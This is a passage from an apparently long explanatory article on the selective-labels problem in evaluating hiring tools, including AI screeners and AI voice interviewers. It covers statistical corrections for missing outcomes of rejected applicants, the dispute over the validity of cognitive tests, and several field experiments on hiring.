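Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. If good service brings bigger tips, his predictions come true whether or not he can judge customers. Supervisors who give high scorers better assignments can likewise make a hiring tool look more accurate than it is.

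A waiter who gives better service to customers he expects to tip well could test his judgment by serving some of them poorly and some of the others well. If his judgment is sound, the test will cost him tips. An employer that hires a few low scorers to see how they do takes the same risk, and takes it now for knowledge that will mostly help with later hiring. Einhorn and Hogarth doubted that people who understood this dilemma would necessarily choose to run such a test.

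### Outcomes that are hidden and outcomes that never exist

Valdrighi and colleagues distinguish two situations that share the same notation. In the first, the outcome exists for everyone, and the decision only affects whether we see it. For example, a patient either has a disease or doesn't, even if a doctor never tests for it. In the second, the outcome exists only if the decision is positive.

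An employer could test next week whether a rejected programmer can write working code. But it can't observe how well the programmer would have performed over two years in the job, because that work never happened. Some rejected applicants take similar jobs elsewhere, and their performance there is evidence about them. However, it also reflects a different manager and team, and the new employer has little reason to share it.

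Li and colleagues studied whether an applicant would get the job if interviewed. That outcome is also missing for people the firm never interviewed, but it is much easier to obtain, since it takes a few interviews rather than two years of employment.

The mathematics can be the same in both situations, and Valdrighi and colleagues' framework covers both, but the evidence that could fill the gap differs. A later test can reveal a particular person's hidden outcome. When the outcome never existed, an employer can at best estimate an average by hiring some similar applicants and seeing how they do. It could learn that about 27% of the low scorers it turns away would have succeeded, but not which ones.

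## Can statistics stand in for the missing outcomes?

Statisticians can estimate how well a score predicts performance among all applicants, but because nobody has seen the rejected ones at work, they have to make assumptions about them. Strong assumptions produce a single figure, while weak ones produce a range that may be too wide to use.

### Correcting for the narrower spread of scores

Psychologists have corrected for range restriction since at least the 1940s. The usual formula is

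R = r × U / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

where r is the correlation among the people hired, U is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among the hired, and R is the estimated correlation among all applicants. An employer that scores everyone who applies can calculate U from its own records.

In the earlier example of hiring the top fifth strictly by score, the correlation fell from 0.50 among all applicants to 0.26 among the hired. The spread of scores among the hired was 0.47 times that among all applicants, so U is 1/0.47, or 2.13. The formula gives 0.26 × 2.13 / √(1 + 0.068 × 3.54) = 0.50, which matches the correlation among all applicants.

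The correction for range restriction assumes that rejected applicants follow the same pattern as the hired. Performance has to rise with the score along a single straight line, with the same scatter around the line at every level. Data on the hired can't confirm this for scores below the cut-off. Suppose a language test matters for call centre work only up to the point of fluency. If everyone hired is fluent, the correlation among the hired (r) is about zero and so is the corrected correlation (R), although the test would have separated fluent applicants from the rest very well.

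The formula fails worse when recruiters use information that was not recorded. When they hired high scorers at random but hand-picked the low scorers, the correlation was zero among the hired and 0.30 among applicants. The formula multiplies the correlation among the hired by U, so zero stays zero whatever the spread of scores. When recruiters hand-picked the high scorers instead, the correlation among the hired was 0.62. The formula raises it to 0.64, further from the 0.30 among applicants.

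Employers often select on several measures, and a more general correction by the statistician D. N. Lawley can handle this if they recorded all of them. It uses how the measures vary and correlate among all applicants to estimate how they would relate to later results if nobody had been rejected. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* applied this method to medical schools that chose students by school grades and admission tests. The method still needs straight-line relationships, and it can't adjust for an interviewer's impression that nobody wrote down.

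### The dispute over cognitive tests

For more than two decades, psychologists cited 0.51 as the correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance, a figure from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. A 2022 re-analysis by Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31, mainly by rejecting the earlier corrections for range restriction.

Writing for practitioners in 2023, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues accepted the formula but objected to the values of U that researchers had used. Few validation studies report how widely applicants' scores varied, so researchers applied the average U from the studies that did to all of them. Those studies were predictive, because only predictive studies include applicants. In many of them the employer had used the test to hire, which greatly narrows the spread of scores among the people hired. But about 80% of all the studies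 were concurrent, and tested employees whom the employer had usually hired by some other method.

How much hiring by another method narrows the spread depends on how closely that method correlates with the test:

spread among employees / spread among applicants = √(1 − c² × (1 − k²))

Here c is the correlation between the test and the method the employer used to hire, and k is the spread of employees' scores on that method divided by the spread of applicants' scores. If the employer hired the top tenth, k is about 0.41. Different selection methods generally correlate at 0.50 or less. At 0.50, employees' scores on the test would still have 89% of the applicants' spread, compared with only 41% if the employer had hired on the test itself.

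The 0.51 rested on tests of workers by the US Employment Service. Hunter had no scores for applicants, so he pooled employees from many jobs and used the spread of their scores instead, which was about 50% wider than the spread within a typical job. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, repeated the calculation on a newer set of the same agency's studies, with about 38,000 people in each set. They reduced the pooled spread by 10%, because applicants for one job vary less than workers in general, and found that the reduced spread was only 6% wider than the spread within a typical job. A re-analysis of the older studies, with the same reduction, implies that it was about 16% wider.

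The table shows how much this one input matters. It applies the formula above to 0.31, which Sackett and colleagues had already corrected for unreliable performance ratings but not for range restriction.

| How much wider applicants' scores spread than employees' | Basis | Estimated correlation among applicants |
|---|---|---|
| No wider | Sackett and colleagues' 2022 estimate | 0.31 |
| 6% | Newer Employment Service studies | 0.33 |
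| 16% | Re-analysis of the older studies | 0.35 |
| About 50% | Hunter's original calculation | 0.44 |

The remaining gap between 0.44 and 0.51 presumably comes from other choices, such as the reliability that Hunter assumed for the ratings.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the case against correcting concurrent studies by describing conditions under which range restriction matters in those studies too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can matter, but only if the test correlates above 0.70 with the hiring method and the employer hires a tenth of applicants or fewer. They consider this implausible as an average across hundreds of studies. The formula for the spread supports their view, because employers that hired the top tenth would need to have used a method that correlated about 0.81 with the test to produce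 Hunter's figure.

Other critics point out that employers often re-validate tests they already use, so the employees in those concurrent studies were hired partly on their test scores. They also say that predictive and concurrent studies find similar correlations, which suggests similar restriction. Sackett and colleagues reply that this comparison mixes two kinds of predictive study. A 1984 review separated them and found an average correlation of 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer did not use the test to hire, and 0.26 where it did. One would expect that order if using the test to hire causes most of the restriction.

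The critics' best objection is to the decision not to correct at all. Sackett and colleagues call this "conservative estimation" and correct only when researchers know or can work out the applicants' spread, a position they repeated in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*. But leaving a correlation uncorrected means assuming that U is exactly 1, and it is almost certainly a little higher. For the older data, about 0.33 to 0.35 seems a better estimate than either 0.31 or 0.51.

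### What newer data add

Recent studies find lower correlations even before correction. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, which Sackett co-wrote, combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The average observed correlation was 0.16, or 0.22 after correction. In the older data, the observed average was about 0.24, judging from the corrected 0.31 and the reliability of 0.60 that Sackett and colleagues used.

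No choice of U can close that gap. Even applying Hunter's 50% on top of the corrected 0.22 would give only about 0.32.

Critics suspected that the recent studies were biased, because researchers often include a cognitive test only to show that some new measure improves on it. Sackett and colleagues compared studies that found such an improvement, studies that looked for one and did not find it, and studies that did not look. They found no difference in the correlations, but described this check as preliminary. They think cognitive tests predict less well now because fewer people work in manufacturing and more work in teams, where cooperation counts as part of performance. Critics answer that jobs have also become more complex, which should make mental ability matter more.

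Others have reached similar figures. *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, by Steel and Fariborzi, also examines overcorrection and the decline over time. Its estimate was as low as 0.16, according to *Strong decrease in predictive validity of IQ tests for work performance* (2024), a Progress Focused blog post that attributes part of the old overestimate to using national norms instead of applicant data.

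The largest recent synthesis, published in the *Journal of Business and Psychology* in 2026, covers more than 109,000 workers in over 200 samples. Dolan (2026) reported in *Intelligence tests are a weaker predictor of job performance than long believed* that intelligence tests had less than half the predictive power of the historical benchmark. If that benchmark is 0.51, the new figure is below about 0.26.

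Several of the critics have not changed their position, and *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping the tests in hiring and admissions. The choice of estimates matters a good deal in practice. Sackett and colleagues calculated that dropping the cognitive test from a set of six selection methods would cut the combined correlation from 0.66 to 0.46 on the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new ones.

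The dispute also changes the standard that vendors and researchers compare AI tools with. HireVue's uncorrected 0.24 for recorded interviews is well above the recent uncorrected estimate of 0.16 for cognitive tests. Amazon's corrected 0.23 for its work simulation is about level with the recent corrected estimate of 0.22. The tools predict no better than before, but cognitive tests have turned out to be weaker predictors.

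Researchers disagree on how much to raise a figure like HireVue's. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a 2026 meta-analysis of admissions tests, gives increases of 0% to 30% for the approach of Sackett and colleagues and 30% to over 70% for that of their critics. If those percentages held for hiring, HireVue's 0.24 would become 0.24 to 0.31 under the first approach and 0.31 to 0.41 or more under the second. A vendor can often get a better estimate by calculating U directly, because its software has scored all the applicants.

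### Weighting the hired to resemble the applicants

Inverse propensity weighting does not need a straight line. It counts some employees more heavily than others, so that the hired as a group resemble the applicants. Each employee's weight is

w = P(hired) / P(hired, given the candidate's data)

Suppose an employer hires 15% of applicants overall, 20% of those with high scores and 10% of those with low scores. A high scorer gets a weight of 0.15/0.20, or 0.75, and a low scorer gets 0.15/0.10, or 1.5. If the employer hired 100 high scorers and 50 low scorers, each group counts as 75 people after weighting, which matches an applicant pool split evenly between them. The analyst then calculates the correlation from the weighted data.

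The employer has to estimate each employee's propensity, or chance of having been hired. It can do this by training a model on past applications and hiring decisions, using data such as résumé text.

Bakhos, Elíasdóttir and colleagues, in *Inverse Propensity Weighting for evaluating employee assessments*, tested the method against the older corrections. All five researchers worked on hiring at Amazon. They simulated applicants, so they knew how everyone would have performed, including those who were rejected. They simulated three situations, with 1,000 datasets at each of three sizes.

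In the first situation, score and performance had the straight-line relationship that the older formulas assume. In the second, 30% of candidates were strong and 70% were weak, and employers hired half of the strong candidates and about 5% of the weak ones. Scores predicted performance only among the strong candidates, and weak candidates made up most of the applicants but only about a fifth of employees. In one such dataset, the correlation was 0.78 among employees and 0.49 among all candidates. In the third situation, strong and weak candidates were equally common and the score helped to tell them apart, so the correlation was lower among employees than among all candidates (0.64 against 0.71 in one dataset).

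The second situation is a particular danger for machine learning. A tool trained on employees' performance may learn patterns that hold only among the kind of people the employer hires. Unless someone corrects the correlation, a developer who picks the tool with the best result among employees will tend to pick such a tool.

The table shows the average error of each method with 10,000 candidates. A positive number means the method overestimated the correlation among all candidates.

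| Method | Straight line | Employees overstate the correlation | Employees understate the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.020 | 0.130 | −0.145 |
| Range restriction, selection on performance (Case I) | 0.014 | 0.225 | 0.089 |
| Range restriction, selection on the score (Case II) | −0.015 | 0.151 | −0.076 |
| Range restriction, selection on an unobserved variable (Case V) | 0.014 | 0.151 | 0.001 |
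| Simple weighting | −0.096 | −0.103 | −0.157 |
| Weighting, rescaled | −0.007 | −0.007 | −0.002 |
| Weighting, largest weights capped | −0.099 | −0.029 | −0.064 |
| Weighting, capped and rescaled | −0.008 | 0.009 | −0.001 |

The Case II formula, which turned 0.26 back into 0.50, increased the error from 0.130 to 0.151 in the second situation. The error was still 0.143 with 100,000 candidates, because more data can't correct a wrong assumption about rejected candidates. Case V did very well in the third situation, but it requires knowing the spread of performance among all applicants, which no employer can observe.

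Simple weighting was worse than no correction in two of the three situations. It tended to underestimate high correlations, which the researchers traced to errors in the estimated propensities. Rescaling, which divides every weight by the average weight, removed nearly all of the problem. They recommend capping the largest weights as well, because this made the results vary less from one dataset to the next.

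### What weighting requires

Weighting works only if every kind of applicant has some chance of being hired, a condition called overlap. An employer that hires strictly by score violates this condition because it has no low-scoring employees to give more weight to. Weighting therefore fails in the case where the range-restriction formula works best. Bakhos and colleagues note that an employer can extend its corrected results only to applicants who meet the basic qualifications, since the rest have no chance of getting the job.

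Overlap can also be too thin. If an employer hires one in 1,000 applicants of some kind, the few it hired have to represent all the others. If one of them had a terrible manager, the whole estimate will move. Capping the weights limits this damage but brings back some of the bias. For 100 employees, Bakhos and colleagues capped the weights at ten times the average.

The other condition is that recruiters used no unrecorded information related to performance. In the example with hand-picked low scorers, 60% of those hired from each group succeeded. Weighting changes how much each group counts but not its success rate, so the weighted correlation is still zero.

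The Amazon simulation does not test this condition. The researchers gave the method each candidate's true chance of being hired, with some noise added. In the straight-line situation, that chance depended on how well the candidate would perform. A model trained on résumé text would not have this information, so the small errors in the table are the best an employer could hope for.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats selective labels as a missing-data problem and builds on "doubly robust" methods, which protect against errors in the propensity model. These methods combine the propensity weights with a second model that predicts how each applicant would have performed, based on the results of similar people who were hired. The estimate is sound if either model is right. But both models learn from the same records, so if a recruiter noticed something those records lack, both can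 be wrong in the same direction.

Weighting is therefore most credible for a résumé screen like the one Li and colleagues studied, and much less so after an interview.

### Comparing lenient and strict recruiters

Some decision-makers are more lenient than others, so outcomes are available for some people whom stricter decision-makers would have rejected. *The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses this in a test called contraction, with judges' bail decisions as the main example. The test compares software with human decision-makers without estimating any missing outcomes, and it can work even when the humans relied on information that wasn't recorded.

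To apply the test to hiring, an employer could divide 1,000 applications at random between two recruiters. Suppose the lenient one hires 100 of 500 applicants, of whom 60 do well and 40 do badly, and the strict one hires 50 of 500, of whom 33 do well and 17 do badly. An analyst then ranks the lenient recruiter's 100 hires by the tool's score and removes the lowest 50. Of the remaining 50, 38 did well and 12 did badly.

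Both routes end with 50 hires from 500 similar applicants, and the analyst has seen how every one of these hires performed. Using the tool to cut 100 hires to 50 left 12 bad hires, while the strict recruiter made 17. The tool did better, although with such small numbers the difference could easily be chance.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If the lenient recruiter had received better applications, an analyst would wrongly credit the tool for their quality. Many employers assign applications by job or location, so a recruiter who handles software engineers may look lenient only because the applicants are strong. An analyst can compare recruiters who handled the same job in the same month and check whether their applicants look alike on paper, but the applicants may still differ in other ways.

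Even with random assignment, the result describes the lenient recruiter and the tool working together. Used alone, the tool might have chosen some of the 400 people the lenient recruiter rejected, and nobody knows how they would have done. Few outcomes are missing if the most lenient decider accepts nearly everyone, as a judge might when deciding which defendants to release. But in hiring, even a lenient recruiter may reject 80% or 90% of applicants. Contraction can therefore show what happens when a tool makes selection stricter, but not what would happen if it selected people every recruiter rejects.

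The same data contain some evidence about false rejections. The lenient recruiter made 50 more hires than the strict one and had 27 more who did well. If the lenient recruiter would have hired everyone the strict one did, about 54% of the applicants whom only the lenient one would hire would do well. This figure doesn't apply to applicants whom both would reject.

Contraction also works only if some recruiters are more lenient than others. If they all follow the same AI score, they will accept and reject much the same people, leaving no lenient decisions to learn from.

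Medical researchers have tried to fill this kind of gap with expert opinion. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient who seems unlikely to recover, and nobody then learns whether the patient would have. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates predictions against actual outcomes where these are certain and against experts' guesses where they are not. An employer could similarly ask assessors to guess how rejected applicants would have performed. But scores from the experts who marked Amazon's simulation correlated only 0.13 with performance before correction, so their guesses would be poor substitutes.

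### Ranges instead of a single figure

The most cautious approach is to calculate the lowest and highest values that the missing outcomes allow. For any kind of applicant, let h be the share the employer hired and s the share of those who succeeded. The success rate among all applicants of that kind must then lie between

h × s and h × s + (1 − h)

The lower limit is calculated as if every rejected applicant would have failed, and the upper limit as if every one would have succeeded. The width of the range equals the share of applicants rejected, which is why the ranges were so wide in the example with hand-picked low scorers.

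The ranges are more useful when an employer accepts most people, as it might at an early stage or for seasonal work. Suppose it accepts 80% of applicants with experience in a similar job, and 75% of those succeed. Then at least 60% of all such applicants would succeed, even if every rejected one would have failed. Suppose it also accepts 70% of another kind of applicant, and only 20% of those succeed. Then at most 44% of that kind would succeed, even if every rejected one would have succeeded. Apart from sampling error, the employer can be certain that a tool that rejects people of the first kind and accepts people of the second makes avoidable mistakes.

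In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, the economists Liu, Molinari and Velez turn this reasoning into a general test. They judge a tool by its error rate in each of two groups and by the difference between the groups' pass rates. A tool is on the "frontier" if no alternative does better on one of these measures without doing worse on another. Their test is whether any possible set of missing outcomes could put an existing tool on the frontier. If none could, they construct a single alternative that makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap in pass rates, whatever the missing outcomes are.

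For example, with the two kinds of applicant above, the employer could accept some people of the first kind in each group in place of the same number of the second. The groups' pass rates would stay the same, and both error rates would fall. But if the tool's weaknesses concern people the employer almost always rejects, the ranges will usually be too wide to prove that any alternative is better. The method also measures error as a yes-or-no mistake and fairness as a difference in pass rates, so its conclusions may not hold for other measures.

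Employers can narrow the ranges with facts and assumptions about how they hired. In the example with hand-picked low scorers, suppose the employer assumes that recruiters judge no worse than chance, so that rejected applicants would succeed no more often than hired ones with similar scores. The upper limit on the success rate then falls to 60% for both groups. If the employer also knows that recruiters chose the high scorers at random, the rate for high scorers is 60%, allowing for chance, while the rate for low scorers is between 6% and 60%. High scorers would then succeed at least as often as low scorers, although the correlation among the hired was zero. The employer can reach this conclusion only if someone recorded how recruiters chose.

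Even a partial record of the variables that drove selection can help. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) proposes an upper limit on how much worse a medical model might perform outside the selected patients it learned from. In the researchers' experiments, the estimate improved as they supplied more of these variables, but it still worked well with only one.

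Ranges can also help an employer decide which missing outcomes to collect. *Hidden Tails* (2026) studies tail risk, the average loss in the worst cases, and calculates how much uncertainty would disappear if a decision maker could see the outcomes of particular people. An employer could divide that reduction by the cost of learning the outcomes, then start with the kinds of applicant for whom the result is highest. It can learn those outcomes only by hiring some people it would otherwise have rejected.

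## What have experiments in real selection shown?

Some organisations have accepted people they would normally have rejected, either to test a selection method or because they had places to fill. By recording how those people did, they observed outcomes that are usually missing and could estimate how many of their rejections were mistakes.

Other researchers have randomly assigned applicants to one of two hiring procedures, such as an interview by a recruiter or an interview by software, and compared those who passed each one. Random assignment makes the two groups of applicants alike on average, so researchers can compare the procedures without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed. But this method tests the whole procedure rather than the score used within it, and researchers still can't count the good candidates whom both procedures reject.

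### Pilots who trained whatever their scores

During the Second World War, psychologists in the Army Air Forces (AAF), the forerunner of the US Air Force, built tests for choosing air crew. To check the tests, the AAF let about 1,000 applicants into pilot training regardless of their scores.

The figures usually quoted come from a 1949 textbook on personnel selection by Robert Thorndike, a psychologist who had worked in the programme. In the whole group, the combined test score correlated 0.64 with success in training. Among the 136 people (about 13%) whose scores would have qualified them, the correlation was 0.18.

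The 0.18 correlation alone would have made the tests look nearly useless. If the correlation among all applicants had been 0.18, the top 13% by score would have been about 0.29 standard deviations better than the average applicant. It was actually 0.64, so they were about 1.04 standard deviations better.

The pilot data also allow a rare check on the range-restriction formula, because the true correlation is known. If the AAF had chosen the 136 strictly by score, the formula would raise 0.18 to about 0.39, less than half of the way to the true value. Chance may explain the rest of the gap. With 136 people, the plausible range around 0.18 runs from about 0.01 to 0.34, and the formula would turn 0.34 into 0.64, the true value. So a correction that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong for one employer with a hundred or so hires.

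### Medical students whom the school had first rejected

In 1979 the University of Texas Medical School at Houston had chosen 150 students when the state legislature told it to expand the class. The school filled 50 more places from applicants it had interviewed and rejected, most of whom no other medical school had accepted. DeVaul and colleagues followed both groups through medical school and the first year of training afterwards. In 1987 they reported no meaningful difference between them in drop-out rates, academic results or clinical performance.

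The school had ranked the two groups differently mainly because of its interviews and the committee's ratings, not their academic records. The result is therefore evidence against the interviews, but we can learn little from it about grades, since the school interviewed only people whose records were good enough.

The groups were small, so the comparison could have missed a weak relationship between ratings and performance. Suppose the two groups' average ratings were two standard deviations apart. If ratings correlated 0.42 with performance, the figure SIOP lists for structured interviews, the school's first choices would have performed 0.84 standard deviations better. If the correlation were 0.10, they would have performed only 0.20 better. With 150 students in one group and 50 in the other, chance could shift the difference by about 0.32 in either direction. The school's ratings clearly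 predicted performance less well than a structured interview would, but they may have had some slight value.

### An algorithm that overrode résumé screeners

Cowgill tested his model of biased and inconsistent recruiters in a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on past records to predict which candidates would pass its interviews. In randomly selected cases, the algorithm overrode the choices of experienced résumé screeners, so some candidates got an interview that a screener would have denied them. The interviews were double-blind, so the interviewers did not know which candidates the algorithm had let through.

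Cowgill compared candidates whom only the algorithm chose with those whom both the algorithm and the screeners chose. The algorithm-only candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer, 18% more likely to accept an offer, and 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive once hired. The company also hired more people in total, so it did not get better staff simply by becoming more selective.

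A screener's approval counted against a candidate, but the algorithm had approved everyone in the comparison, so the difference reflects only what the screener added. The gains came from candidates without the usual credentials, such as a degree from an elite college, a referral or previous experience. These candidates were 12% less likely to show signs of a competing offer when negotiating their salary, which suggests that other employers were overlooking them too.

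Some of Cowgill's other findings bear on how hard the improvement was to get:

- A simple linear formula with few variables recovered between 70% and 90% of the gain in productivity. The screeners had mostly given the wrong weight to a few facts, though finding the right weights may have required the complex model first.
- When Cowgill combined the two judgments statistically, nearly all the weight went to the algorithm. There was no group of candidates for whom the screeners judged better.
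- The algorithm could mark candidates down for inexperience and still help inexperienced people, because the screeners had marked them down more. An auditor who read only the algorithm's weights would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

This experiment is the strongest published evidence that a machine-learning tool can improve on human résumé screening, and it includes productivity on the job. It covers one company and one occupation, and the paper dates from 2020. The design can reveal false rejections only among candidates whom the algorithm liked and a screener would have rejected. Nobody interviewed the candidates whom both would have rejected, so the experiment can't show how well the algorithm's score correlates with performance among all applicants.

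### Giving a bonus for uncertainty

Cowgill's algorithm learned about unusual candidates because screeners had been inconsistent enough to let a few through. An employer can also seek out such candidates on purpose. Li and colleagues did this with an upper-confidence-bound rule, the method behind the "exploring model" described earlier. Instead of ranking applicants by their estimated chance of success, it ranks them by the most optimistic estimate that the data reasonably allow:

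optimistic score = estimated success rate + c × standard error of the estimate

The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is, and it shrinks as the employer hires more people of that kind. The employer chooses c, which sets how much weight that uncertainty gets.

The earlier tool required an estimated success rate of at least 40% and so permanently shut out career changers. The table applies the optimistic score with c = 1 to that example, for both career changers and a second kind of applicant who would succeed only 30% of the time.

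| Kind of applicant | Hired so far | Succeeded | Estimate | Standard error | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career changers (true rate 60%) | 10 | 3 | 30% | 14 points | 44% |
| Career changers, later | 20 | 9 | 45% | 11 points | 56% |
| Second kind (true rate 30%) | 10 | 3 | 30% | 14 points | 44% |
| Second kind, later | 20 | 6 | 30% | 10 points | 40% |
| Second kind, later still | 30 | 9 | 30% | 8 points | 38% |

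After ten hires, the two kinds of candidate look the same, and the tool keeps both in consideration because it has so little data on them. Ten more hires show that the career changers do well enough to stay in. The tool drops the second kind after 20 more. If the employer could otherwise have hired people with a 40% success rate, it ends up with about two fewer good employees from those 20 hires. In return, it can now hire career changers who succeed 60% of the time.

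Li and colleagues tested the models on the firm's past applicants, not in a live trial. They calculated whom each model would have chosen, then estimated how many of those people the firm would have hired after an interview. For applicants the firm never interviewed, they used inverse propensity weighting.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Estimated share hired after interview | Share who are Black or Hispanic |
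|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

The firm would have needed about ten interviews per hire with its recruiters, three with the standard model and four with the exploring model. The five-point gap between the models is roughly what the firm would lose by exploring. Both models chose more women than the recruiters did. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the exploring model still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

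Weighting can't account for unrecorded information, so Li and colleagues also used the firm's random assignment of applications to strict and lenient screeners. This let them study applicants who got an interview only because they drew a lenient screener. Among these applicants, those with high exploring scores were more likely to be hired.

All these figures measure whether the firm hired someone, and a firm with poor interviewers could hire a larger share of its interviewees without ending up with better staff. For the few hires with performance ratings and promotion records, both models' scores tracked those outcomes better than the scores of a model trained to imitate the recruiters. That is encouraging, but the firm had already chosen all of those people. Real data also haven't yet shown that the exploring model's bonus is useful, since neither model visibly learned anything over the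 16 months.

The rule makes it harder for an employer to measure a tool's validity. Once the data are fixed, it either selects an applicant or doesn't, so applicants below the cutoff have no chance of being selected. A lottery gives each applicant a known chance, which analysts can use to weight the results correctly.

### AI interviewers against human interviewers

The largest randomised experiment on AI in hiring, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), compares interview procedures. The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025 the company received 70,884 applications and found 67,056 of them eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and the remaining 13,396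 to a choice between the two.

The AI agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. After the interview, applicants took a test of language and analytical skills. The AI agent did not score anyone. A human recruiter decided whether to make an offer, using the test results and the recording and transcript of the interview.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
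|---|---|---|
| Received an offer, per 1,000 applicants | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job, per 1,000 applicants | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after a month, per 1,000 applicants | 46 | 54 |
| Share of starters still employed after a month | 82% | 82% |

Jabarian and Henkel report increases of 12%, 18% and 17% for the first three results, all very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the company's recruiters who were surveyed, 48% had predicted that AI interviews would lower retention.

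The last row, calculated from the researchers' counts, shows that people who started the job after an AI interview were no more likely to stay a month than people who started after a human one. The whole retention advantage came earlier, because applicants interviewed by AI received more offers and those who accepted were more likely to start. In March 2026 Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* described a 6% advantage in retention among people who had accepted an offer and started, but in the paper that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

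The AI interviews may have helped recruiters choose better, or only led them to make more offers. The company had no fixed number of places, so recruiters made an offer to anyone they considered good enough. If they had merely lowered the bar from the top 8.7% of applicants to the top 9.7%, the average hire's performance would have fallen by only about 0.02 standard deviations, even with a correlation of 0.42 between recruiters' judgment and performance. No study of this size could detect that difference, so equal retention among those who started doesn't rule out a lower bar.

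A lower hiring standard doesn't fully explain the extra hires. Among people who accepted an offer, 73% started the job after an AI interview, compared with 69% after a human one. Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten of the 14 planned topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones, and recruiters ended interviews early much more often than the AI did. Recruiters may have rejected some applicants who would have been hired if the conversation had continued. Under either explanation, the company had been losing people it could have used. For every 1,000 applicants, AI interviews brought in about ten more starters, about eight of whom stayed at least a month.

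There is less evidence on performance itself. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of those hired. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, point out that productivity records covered only some of the workers. Jabarian has since said, in a video for Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*, that the retention advantage lasts up to four months.

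Several features of the trial limit what an employer can take from it:

- The recruiter who conducted a human interview also evaluated it, while a recruiter who had never spoken to the applicant evaluated each AI interview. The trial can't separate the effect of the AI's questions from the effect of judging someone at a distance.
- The recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and gave those applicants higher interview scores, mostly by moving them from low to medium.
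- The jobs have very high turnover, so a month's stay matters to this company more than it would to most employers.
- The company supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid position there as Chief AI Economist.

Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI, and they had lower language and analytical scores than those who chose a person. Random assignment matters because a company that let applicants choose and then compared the two groups would have mistaken this difference for an effect of the AI.

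### Managers who overrule a test

In both the Philippine trial and Cowgill's experiment, people made the final hiring decisions. A 2018 study by the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li examined whether managers should also be free to override a test score. It covered 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could ignore the grade.

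The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. People hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. The researchers also looked at exceptions, in which a manager hired a yellow applicant and passed over a green one. Managers who made more exceptions had hires who left sooner, when they should have had better hires if they were making exceptions because they had noticed something the test had missed.

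The study didn't randomly assign the test or the managers to locations, so its evidence is much weaker than a randomised trial's. A firm might have introduced the test first where managers were already improving their hiring. A manager at an unpleasant site may hire many applicants rated yellow because those rated green turn the job down, and staff would leave that site sooner whoever made the decisions. The study compared managers with similar applicants, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. The outcome was length of stay, so a manager who hired excellent workers who then left for other jobs would look like a poor judge.

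An employer could settle the question by randomly choosing which managers may overrule the test. Until one does, the study is useful mainly because it agrees with better-designed work. In Cowgill's experiment and Li and colleagues' data, human judgment also added nothing detectable to the information on the résumé.

### A trial that an employer could run

None of these experiments gives the correlation between an AI tool's score and job performance among all applicants. To measure it, an employer has to hire some people at random. The number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

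n = (2.80 / arctanh r)² + 3

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the significance level, and 0.84, which sets the 80%. Arctanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, rescales correlations so that chance error is about the same size for all of them. For r = 0.20, arctanh r is 0.203 and n is 194.

| Correlation to detect | Random hires needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 783 |
| 0.15 | 347 |
| 0.20 | 194 |
| 0.30 | 85 |

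If a tool's scores have a correlation of 0.24 with job performance among applicants, an employer that hires only the top-scoring tenth would see a correlation of about 0.10 among its staff. It would need nearly 800 hires to detect the relationship, compared with about 135 if it hired at random.

If the tool works, an employer that hires everyone by lottery will get fewer good hires. In the first section's example, 67 of every 100 hires do well with the tool and 50 with a lottery, so 194 random hires would include about 33 fewer good ones. A mixed design loses far fewer. Suppose an employer has 200 places and 2,000 applicants who meet the basic requirements. Instead of hiring the top 200 by score, it draws 150 by lot from those 200 and 50 by lot from the other 1,800. If r is 0.24, about 67% of the first group and 48% of the second will do well, and their average performance will differ by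 0.47 standard deviations. The employer has roughly an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and it ends up with about nine fewer good hires than if it had hired the top 200.

If the tool doesn't work, the trial costs nothing in quality, because people below the cut-off are as good as those above it.

The 50 extra hires also let an employer estimate its false rejections, which it could not do otherwise. If 24 of the 50 do well, between about 34% and 62% of the other rejected applicants would have done well too.

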